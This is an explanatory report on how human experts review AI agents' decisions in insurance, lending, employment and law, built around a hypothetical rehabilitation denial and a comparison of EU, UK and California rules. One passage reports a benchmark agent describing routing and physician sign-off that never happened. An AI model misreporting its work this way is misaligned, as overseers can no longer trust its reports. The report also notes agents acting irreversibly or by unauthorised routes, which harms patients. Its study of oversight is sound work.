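# Expert human review of AI agent decisions with legal or regulatory consequences

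## What expert review of an AI agent's decision involves

In expert human review, a person with professional standing checks what an AI agent has recommended or done and has the power to change it. This review matters most for decisions with legal or regulatory consequences, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment or a law firm's court filing.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, contrast agents with earlier AI systems, which produce a discrete output each time a person asks for one. Agents pursue a goal over long sequences of actions, with only limited or intermittent oversight. A qualified reviewer is a person whose licence, training or appointment entitles them to make the decision under review themselves, without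 the agent. Clerical checks, such as confirming the address on a letter, are useful but are not expert review.

### A denial of inpatient rehabilitation

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman is in hospital after a stroke, and her doctors want to move her to an inpatient rehabilitation facility, which provides intensive therapy after strokes and brain injuries. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, so a private insurer runs her benefits under Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. The insurer will pay for the stay only if it agrees beforehand, a step called prior authorization. Insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions for Medicare Advantage members in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy research organisation KFF.

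The insurer's agent works through her request as follows.

1. It opens the request, confirms her membership and finds the insurer's coverage policy for inpatient rehabilitation.
2. It searches the hospital's records and picks out the documents that look relevant. It finds a therapist's note from day two, when she tired after half an hour of exercise. It misses the note from day five, when she managed two hours.
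3. It summarises what it found.
4. It compares the summary with the policy, which covers only patients who can take part in an intensive programme.
5. It recommends a denial, suggests a skilled nursing facility instead, drafts the letter and puts the case in a physician's queue.

The physician sees a recommendation, half a page of summary and two buttons, one to approve the denial and one to reject it.

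The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* requires a plan that expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary to have a physician or another appropriate health professional review the case first. The reviewer must have a current, unrestricted licence and enough expertise to judge the case, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria.

Those criteria are harder to apply than the five steps suggest. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the documents required for such a stay in *Inpatient Rehabilitation Hospitals & Inpatient Rehabilitation Units*. They include a detailed screening by a licensed or certified clinician in the 48 hours before admission and an individual plan of care from a rehabilitation physician. Specialists interpret these requirements differently, a problem described in *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient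 Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026), an audit by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). So the physician may face a case in which the agent's decision is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

### Reviewing a score and reviewing an agent's work

Insurers and banks used scoring models long before they used agents. A scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as age, diagnosis and days in hospital, and returns one number, such as a predicted length of stay. The input fields are the same for every patient, so the reviewer knows what information the model used and can compare the number with the patient's file. The data may be wrong or the model may be poor, but the reviewer has only one output to question, and the model has taken no other actions.

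The agent in the rehabilitation case chose its own inputs and made its mistake at step 2. The later steps are consistent with that mistake. The summary matches the documents the agent found, the agent quotes the policy accurately, and the denial follows from the two together. A physician who compares the recommendation with the summary will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the physician has to open the hospital record and look for something that isn't on the screen, which is much of the work the insurer bought the agent to avoid. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, makes the physician less likely to look.

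The closest test of this kind of work is *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), which had agents process cases in simulated health-care offices. (The lead authors work at a company, Actava AI.) In the insurer's office, a case passes from intake to a nurse, then to a physician if the nurse cannot approve it, then to a formal determination and a letter. The best of 30 combinations of model and software completed 41.3% of the insurer's cases correctly. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so that figure is a poor guide to today's rate, and the agents' errors are more informative. Of 2,250 attempts at insurer cases across all 30 combinations, 419 succeeded. In 568 attempts the agent had the relevant facts and judged them wrongly, in 396 it left out a required step, and in 303 it misread the policy.

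A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary can miss that the work was never done. In one trial, an agent with a cataract case wrote an orderly message describing the routing, the nurse's review and the physician's sign-off, but it had not used a single tool and none of those steps had happened. This evidence calls for some caution because Chen and colleagues relied largely on another AI model to describe why each attempt failed. The agents also played the physician themselves, so the test did not measure how many errors a human physician would have stopped.

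Agents also take actions along the way, and some can't be undone. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that help patients obtain care, gives the example of releasing medical records to the wrong party. In the rehabilitation case, an agent could email the woman's file to the wrong hospital at step 2, before the physician had anything to approve. *BABA-Bench* also distinguishes failing to get a patient a walker from getting it by an invalid route, for instance without her permission. A reviewer who looks only at the result will miss the invalid route.

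*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that approving each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while looking for patterns afterwards is too coarse to prevent harm that builds up over many small actions. It proposes that the responsible person set the rules before the agent starts, including the conditions under which it must hand over to a human (approval triggers), then inspect its work afterwards and adjust the rules. In the rehabilitation case, an obvious trigger is to make the agent stop at every recommended denial and wait for a physician, but this would not address a badly conducted document search.

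Inspecting an agent's decision afterwards depends on an action log, which records what the agent read, which tools it used and what it did. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical AI, found that agents assembled from several tools and services often lack a record that links all the steps, which makes a failure hard to reconstruct. The survey covers agents that prepare actions and leave execution to a clinician.

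 Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, names the same difficulty among the risks that agents pose at US brokerage firms.

Some insurers say they avoid the problem by never letting AI refuse anything. Nathan Frank, chief technology officer of the insurer Aetna, says in TechTarget's *Aetna CTO talks prior auth AI strategy, AI governance* that "AI is not going to deny care". He says Aetna's system approves about 82% of requests in real time, sends the rest to people, and gathers the information they need. But the error in the rehabilitation case entered when the information was gathered. Stacie Sutter, who works on payer strategy at Ensemble Health Partners, objects in the same article that the technology helps determine which cases enter the process that can end in a denial, even if a person writes the denial. Deciding which cases go to a reviewer, and to which one, is called routing, and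 at Aetna the software does much of it.

### Legal and regulatory consequences

A decision has legal consequences when it changes what somebody is entitled to or owes. It has regulatory consequences when it fulfils or breaches a firm's duty to a regulator. The rehabilitation denial is an example from insurance, because the patient loses payment for a stay that her plan might have had to cover. In banking, an agent makes the same type of decision when it refuses a loan application.

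An agent's mistake can have legal or regulatory consequences even when it refuses no one's request. If a drug maker's agent sorts incoming reports of side effects and labels a serious one as minor, the company may miss its deadline for informing the regulator, and other patients go on taking the drug. In legal practice, an agent that files a brief commits the client to an argument before a judge, and the lawyer whose name is on the brief has to explain any cited precedent that does not exist.

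A significant decision is one that has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. It is also an adverse decision if it goes against that person, as a denial, refusal or termination does. The woman with the stroke has every reason to complain about the decision in her case. Nobody has the same reason to complain about the mislabelled side-effect report or a request that the agent wrongly approves, so errors like these are found only if someone looks for them.

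### Prior approval, sampling review and appeal review

Prior approval is review before the agent's decision takes effect. It differs from prior authorization, which is the insurer's check on the doctor. It is the only form of review that can spare the patient the denial altogether. If the physician opens the record and finds the day-five note, the patient goes to rehabilitation and never learns that the agent advised against it. Prior approval takes a professional's time on every case, which is one practical reason to limit it to adverse decisions. KFF puts the overall denial rate in Medicare Advantage below 8%, which, applied to 53 million decisions, is as many as 4 million denials a year. If physicians review only denials, they will not catch wrongful approvals.

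In sampling review, a reviewer examines a selected share of decisions, usually after they have taken effect. The insurer might have a physician decide 50 of last month's cases again from the original records. This comes too late for most patients in the sample, though the insurer can reopen a case. Still, if the physician notices that the agent keeps missing later therapy notes, the review can prevent the next few hundred errors of the same kind. Sampling can also catch wrongful approvals and wrongful denials that nobody contested. But small samples often miss rare errors. If 2% of the agent's denials are wrong, a random sample of 50 denials will contain no wrong ones about 36% of the time.

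Reviewing many cases together can reveal patterns that a physician approving one case at a time would have trouble seeing. For example, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* traced some of the high denial rates to outside contractors, and the insurers later reversed many of those contractors' denials.

Appeal review happens when the person affected challenges the decision. Medicare Advantage members have several levels of appeal. The 2007 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations already listed reconsideration by the insurer, automatic review by an independent outside body if the insurer upholds its denial, and then, for members who keep appealing, hearings before a judge and eventually the courts.

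Few patients use even the first level of appeal. According to KFF, which draws on the inspector general's findings, insurers denied 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, patients appealed 31% of the denials, and 43% of those appeals ended in approval. At those rates, out of 1,000 requests, insurers deny 540, and patients appeal about 167 of those denials and win about 72, leaving 373 that are never appealed. Nobody knows how many of the 373 were wrong, and the patients who appeal may well have stronger cases. But if one in five was wrong, about 75 patients were wrongly denied and never appealed, slightly more than the number who won on appeal. These figures cover denials whether or not an AI system was involved.

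The pattern extends beyond rehabilitation. Patients won about half of their appeals at five large insurers in 2025, according to a Bloomberg News analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026), and many patients don't know they can appeal.

A successful appeal restores the payment, but the patient's care has still been delayed. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. The inspector general's report, quoted at length in Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, links longer waits for rehabilitation after a brain injury to less recovery of function and greater care needs later. Winning on day six would be much better for the woman with the stroke than losing, but worse than having a physician read her whole file on day one.

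### Three questions and the evidence on them

Anyone setting up expert review has to choose which of the agent's decisions go to a reviewer. An insurer, for example, could send a physician every denial or only the doubtful ones, and could include a share of the approvals as well.

The physician must also understand the agent's output. In the rehabilitation case, a half-page summary was not enough, but a physician with a full queue will not read the complete action log, which might run to hundreds of entries. The physician needed something between the two that would have exposed the missing note, perhaps just a list of the documents that the agent did not open.

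The remaining question is who is responsible if the physician approves the denial and the patient is harmed as a result. The Code of Federal Regulations makes the insurer's medical director responsible for the clinical accuracy of all the insurer's decisions on medical necessity. It leaves open what the reviewing physician owes the patient, and how blame is divided between the insurer as deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system in its work) and the provider that built or sold the system.

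The evidence on these questions includes legal rules and formal models. Laws and supervisory guidance specify who must review which decisions and when, but they don't show whether, for example, a physician required to review a file actually read it. Formal models can identify which cases are worth a reviewer's time, given the error rates of the agent and the reviewer and the harm each kind of mistake would do. The results are only as reliable as those numbers, which firms often have to guess.

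Researchers can measure part of reviewers' performance in experiments by planting errors in a system's recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is possible because the researchers know the right answers in advance. However, participants usually work on prepared cases, without a real patient or backlog.

Records from working systems reflect real patients and backlogs, but they don't show which decisions were correct. The inspector general found that the share of appealed rehabilitation denials that insurers reversed ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The rates alone don't show whether the insurer at 86% is denying care carelessly. KFF offers another possible explanation for high reversal rates, which is that an insurer may reverse a denial early to keep the case from the independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's quality rating.

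Court cases show whom judges have held responsible and why, but only in disputes that someone had the money and stamina to bring. Studies of blame fill part of that gap by asking people to apportion fault in cases described to them, but their opinions have no legal force.

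## General laws on automated decisions

The EU, the UK and California each have laws on automated decisions that apply across industries. Under most of these laws, a decision counts as automated if a person contributes too little to it, and it is then banned or subject to extra duties. The laws protect the people whom decisions are about, such as someone refused a loan or dismissed from a job. They do little about a mislabelled side-effect report or a legal brief that cites an invented precedent, which fall mainly under professional rules.

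### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

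Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee sign every refusal and arguing that the employee had made the decision. The article doesn't specify what the employee must do, but the EU's data protection authorities set a standard in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under those guidelines, a token gesture does not count as review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the review falls short, the decision is treated as solely automated and is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

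Another way around the article was to split the work between two companies, with one calculating a score and the other making the decision. The leading authority on this arrangement is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

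The German court found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low. Because the lender drew so strongly on the score, the CJEU held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA had produced the score automatically, so a bank employee's later part in the refusal did not take it outside the article. The CJEU also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave people like OQ with no explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains.

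The same reasoning could apply to an agent's recommendation. Suppose a bank's reviewers see each recommended refusal with half a page of reasons, and they sign nearly all the refusals. A court could well conclude that the automated decision was made when the agent produced the recommendation. The comparison is closest when another company runs the agent as a service and passes the result to the bank, because the bank may be no more able to explain the refusal than OQ's lender was. It is weaker when the bank runs the agent itself, because the CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and a bank can look up what its own agent did, at least if it keeps an action log.

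The ruling sets no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. So a recommendation's legal status may depend on how reviewers use it, and could differ between two banks that use the same agent.

Reviewers' conduct is hard to measure, though. If an agent is right about 97 of every 100 refusals, a reviewer who catches every error will agree with it 97 times, and one who approves everything unread will agree 100 times. Their agreement rates differ by only three percentage points, so a very high rate is a reason to investigate but is not conclusive on its own. The UK regulator took a similar view. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), it warned that decisions may count as solely automated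 if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

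Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The article covers significant decisions whether they help or harm the person, while the same Act's rules for the police cover only adverse ones.

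The Act doesn't define "meaningful", and Article 22D allows a minister to decide by regulation which cases qualify. The Act's separate rule for the intelligence services helps show what the word adds. Under that rule, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The decision in the rehabilitation case would therefore not count as entirely automated, even if the physician with two buttons never opened the file. Article 22A requires involvement in the decision itself, and an unused opportunity is hard to describe as involvement.

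Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A UK bank can now refuse a credit card application with no human involved, as long as it meets the other requirements of data protection law and provides four safeguards under Article 22C. It must give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

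The rules are stricter for health data. Article 22B bans solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, with two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. The second applies if the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law, but in either case the organisation must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. So if the rehabilitation case happened at a private insurer in the UK, a denial that a physician approved without reading the case could be unlawful. A bank that reviewed credit card refusals just as carelessly might only have to provide the safeguards.

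#### The regulator's draft guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. One chapter, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives a non-exhaustive list of what a reviewer should do or have. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
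- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Prior approval can therefore satisfy the test, but sampling review and appeal review cannot. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The ICO gives the example of an HR manager whose involvement does count because they review the records of an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness.

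The criterion about relevant data does not suit an agent that chooses its own documents. It refers to the data on which the decision was based, and in the rehabilitation case that data did not include the therapist's note from day five. A physician could meet the criterion as written by studying every document the agent used, and still approve a wrong denial. The ICO may not intend this, and its list of criteria is open-ended, but a firm that designs its review screen around the wording could easily omit the hospital record.

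The missing note is more likely to be found after the denial. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which the person affected can request after a solely automated decision. The reviewer should then see all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and must consider any new evidence from that person. The patient or her therapist could send in the day-five note if they knew that the agent had missed it.

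To make that possible, the draft requires an explanation of the individual decision, including which factors contributed to it. The ICO also recommends an audit trail of the key decision points. The organisation normally has one month to act on a challenge, which is a long time for a patient in hospital after a stroke, and can take two more if the request is complex.

#### Agents and the status of the guidance

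The draft covers automated decisions in general. On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises. The ICO expects organisations to assess how the rules apply across an agent's whole workflow, because a series of small decisions can add up to a significant effect. Human input at one point in the chain is not necessarily meaningful, so a single sign-off at the end, as in the rehabilitation case, may not be enough. The ICO also points to logging that lets organisations reconstruct what an agent did, and to human involvement at critical moments.

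A similar problem occurs without agents. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who rejects candidates with a click because of their low automated scores. Successful candidates in the same process may have had a full human assessment. An organisation can therefore pass the test of meaningful human involvement for some people but not others.

The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, schedules the final version for winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November 2026. Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) says that separate guidance on agents should follow in spring 2027. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated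 decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicts that the code will take effect no earlier than 2027 and says that courts will have to take it into account. Until then, the articles bind UK firms, and the ICO's five criteria show how it is likely to interpret them.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how organisations build and use AI systems. It applies alongside the GDPR, so a bank in the EU may have to comply with both for the same loan refusal. The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness, for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and for hiring and dismissal. It also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and health care.

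Some decisions in this field are not on the list or are borderline. A private health insurer's refusal to pay for one hospital stay is neither pricing nor, on an ordinary reading, risk assessment. The entry on justice covers systems for courts and similar bodies, not a law firm's drafting agent. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. But a system that profiles people cannot use this exemption, so a bank would find it hard to exempt an agent that evaluates loan applicants by saying that it only collects documents.

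Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
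- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months.

These duties concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 does not require a human to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where in most cases at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The right amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. A bank might argue that one trained employee watching the overall pattern of refusals is enough, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still make the individual refusals unlawful. The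 last ability on the list, using a stop button, helps when an agent takes a long series of actions but comes too late for a single quick action that can't be undone.

The Act has no rule that treats a decision as solely automated when the human review is only a formality. A deployer that assigns oversight to people without training or authority breaches Article 26 and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). The outcome is less clear for a deployer whose well-trained overseers approve everything. It could produce their certificates and job descriptions, and the regulator would have to argue that the overseers lacked support, perhaps because they had only 40 seconds for each case.

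The Annex III duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There is therefore no record yet of how regulators enforce Articles 14 and 26 for these uses.

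### California's two sets of rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency has adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations define a significant decision as one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or health care.

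The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

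The phrase "any other information" makes this test better suited to agents than the ICO's draft. The day-five note is relevant whether or not the agent found it, so a physician who read only the agent's summary would have trouble meeting the condition. The condition might also take a lot of work to follow literally, because a reviewer can't know that an unopened record is irrelevant without some idea of what it contains.

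If the human review is only a formality, the regulations cover the technology. The business must then notify people before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is when people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. A business can therefore choose between real human review of every decision and automated decisions that people can appeal, much as a UK bank can.

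The regulations' list of decisions doesn't include insurance, and the underlying privacy act exempts much of the medical and financial information that other privacy laws protect. So the regulations probably wouldn't cover the rehabilitation denial, and they might not cover many ordinary loan refusals.

California has gone further on workplace discipline and dismissal, with a law on automated decision systems in employment that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and that applies from 1 July 2027. He had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, which Fisher Phillips' *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace* describes. The new law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits an employer from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on it primarily, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output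 if the human cannot corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

Under SB 947, a manager who finds nothing to support a recommended dismissal has to drop the recommendation, even without evidence that it is wrong. In an ordinary approval queue, a reviewer with no definite objection will tend to let the recommendation through.

The text's weak point is that it lets the manager count the data that produced the output as support, instead of requiring other evidence such as personnel files, work products or witness interviews. Suppose an agent misses a warehouse worker's approved leave and recommends dismissing her for low productivity. Her manager could check the same productivity figures, find them low and confirm the recommendation without consulting her personnel file, which would have shown the leave.

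SB 947 makes merely formal review riskier in court. Once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. If the manager only clicked to approve the decision, the employer would be making a false statement in that notice. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but courts can also award other relief, including punitive damages. A collective agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management. Employers subject to California's privacy act must also follow the privacy regulations.

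### The tests side by side

| Law | Decisions covered | What the human must do or be able to do | If review is only formal | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Have authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all relevant data (regulators' guidelines) | The decision is unlawful unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it | In force; SCHUFA extends it to scores on which others draw strongly |
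| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kinds of effect, favourable or adverse | Be meaningfully involved before the decision applies; the ICO's draft adds five criteria | Four safeguards apply; a ban applies to sensitive data, with exceptions | In force since 5 February 2026; guidance still in draft |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Uses on the high-risk list, such as credit scoring and dismissal | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | The deployer risks a fine if overseers lack competence, training, authority or support | Annex III duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
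| California privacy regulations | Lending, housing, education, work and health care, with large exemptions | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Duties of notice and explanation apply, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal | In effect; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output with the system's data or other evidence | The employer breaks the law if it relied primarily on the system | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

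None of these laws requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of an agent's errors. A firm can appoint a qualified reviewer, give her full authority, record every approval and still miss most of the errors. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, reports that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Even if they all complied consistently, competent reviewers with the power to overrule an agent might not notice when it is wrong.

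## Decisions reserved to licensed professionals in health care, medicines and law

The test in general laws on automated decisions is whether a person took a real part in the decision. Rules for particular sectors go further by specifying which kind of professional must make certain decisions, such as refusing treatment as medically unnecessary or releasing a batch of medicine for sale. A well-trained insurance manager with full authority to overrule an agent might satisfy the general laws, but in California she can't refuse a hospital stay as medically unnecessary unless she has a clinical licence.

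### Health insurance denials

The best-known state law on this point is California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (SB 1120, 2024), which has applied since 1 January 2025. It covers insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software in deciding whether requested care is medically necessary, a process called utilization review that includes prior authorization. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues of the case, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

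California reserved denials of care to clinicians long before SB 1120. The older provision bars any "individual" without a licence from denying care, but an insurer could have argued that software isn't an individual. SB 1120 closed that gap and specified that the clinician must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software must use the same kinds of information and may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

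Some of the law's practical details may matter as much as the ban. When an insurer denies a request, its written notice to the doctor must give the name and direct telephone number or extension of the professional responsible. The treating doctor can then call and ask why a patient who managed two hours of therapy doesn't qualify for rehabilitation. That call would be awkward for a professional who had approved the denial without reading it. The insurer normally has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces a serious threat to her health. A health plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime.

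The word "delay" could also cause trouble for insurers. Suppose an agent approves most requests within seconds and puts the rest in a queue for a physician. The agent has denied nothing, but patients are waiting because it put them in the queue. An insurer would presumably reply that the law requires the queue, which seems a fair answer as long as the wait stays within the statutory deadlines.

Federal law overrides nearly all state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would not govern the rehabilitation case even if the patient lived in California. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers, allows them to use AI to assist with coverage decisions before the clinical review that federal rules require. The insurer remains responsible for whether each decision follows the coverage rules,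 and must base it on the patient's own medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

CMS gives the example of a model that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. An insurer may use the prediction to help decide coverage, but it can't stop paying just because the predicted date has arrived. Somebody has to reassess the patient first. The insurer also can't let a model change the coverage criteria over time, because any criteria the insurer creates must be public.

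According to another answer in the memo, if the physician of the woman with the stroke orders care in a particular type of facility and she meets Medicare's criteria for it, the insurer may not redirect her elsewhere. It may offer a skilled nursing facility as an alternative, and she may accept. So the agent's suggestion was lawful as an offer, but the insurer could require it in place of rehabilitation only if she did not meet the criteria for rehabilitation. The therapist's note from day five was evidence that she met them.

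Other states apply the same idea differently. According to *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, a blog post from the health-care email company Paubox, Washington's SB 5395 prohibits insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care during prior authorization. A licensed or otherwise qualified health professional must make the final adverse decision. AI may assist if it accounts for the patient's individual condition and the insurer periodically reviews its performance. Utah's SB 319 requires the professional to exercise independent medical judgment instead of relying on an AI recommendation.

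These differences would affect how a patient could challenge a denial. In Washington, a physician who approves an agent's denial after a glance has made the final decision, as the law requires, but the patient could still argue that the insurer relied solely on AI. In Utah, the patient could challenge the physician's reasoning directly. Proving that a physician didn't exercise independent judgment is difficult in either state, because the signature looks the same with or without it. Maryland, Arizona, Connecticut, Nebraska and Texas have passed comparable laws, according to an overview on Mondaq.

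### Why the rules reserve denials and not approvals

Most of these laws are stricter about adverse decisions than favorable ones. The Medicare Advantage rule, as published by FindLaw (2025), requires clinical review only when the insurer expects to issue a wholly or partly adverse decision, so an agent can approve a request without a clinician.

SB 1120 is less clear about whether approvals require a clinician. Its provision allowing an insurer's staff to approve requests does not mention a licence, and its ban on software covers denying, delaying and modifying requests but not approving them. However, the sentence after the ban reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which on an ordinary reading includes approvals. That sentence refers back to the provision on denials, which supports a narrower reading that excludes approvals. Insurers that approve requests automatically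 in California depend on the narrower reading.

One argument for the asymmetry is that a wrongful denial leaves the patient without care or waiting for it, and most patients never appeal. The insurer loses money on a wrongful approval, but it has the staff and data to look for such losses. Wrongful denials are also common enough to worry about. A 2022 review by the HHS inspector general, cited in Times Leader's *Rep. Bresnahan pushes for prior authorization reform in Congress*, found that 13% of the Medicare Advantage denials in its sample were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules.

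The same article also cites a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which 94% of physicians said that prior authorization delays necessary care. Physicians dislike prior authorization and have an interest in saying so, but requiring a second clinician to sign every approval seems unlikely to make it faster. At the volumes KFF reports, that requirement would add roughly 49 million reviews a year in Medicare Advantage alone.

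Another argument, and perhaps the best one, for laws that let software approve treatment requests but not deny them is that the treating physician has already examined the patient and asked for the treatment. If an agent approves the request, a licensed person has still judged the care necessary, but if it denies the request, it overrules the only clinician who has seen the patient.

The argument is weaker when the doctor who asks for a treatment is also paid for it. A patient whose insurer wrongly approves spinal surgery faces the risks of an operation she didn't need, and other members share the cost through their premiums. Some doctors bill fraudulently, and an agent that approves whatever matches the policy would be an attractive target for them.

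The line between approving and denying is also less clear than the laws imply. An agent could approve ten days of rehabilitation when the doctor requested twenty, or a skilled nursing facility instead of rehabilitation. SB 1120 covers such decisions with the word "modify", and the federal rule with "partially" adverse. Neither covers informal pressure well. Suppose the agent messages the hospital that a request for skilled nursing would be approved today, and a discharge planner with a full ward withdraws the original request. The insurer has denied nothing, so no physician has to review the case.

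Reserving only denials to licensed professionals also leaves wrongful approvals unexamined. SB 1120 requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically. Those reviews could include wrongful approvals, but the law doesn't specify a method.

On balance, treating denials differently from approvals makes sense for prior approval, if "denial" includes partial denials and pressure to withdraw a request. The objections about approvals are valid, but reviewing a sample of approvals can address most of them without delaying every patient.

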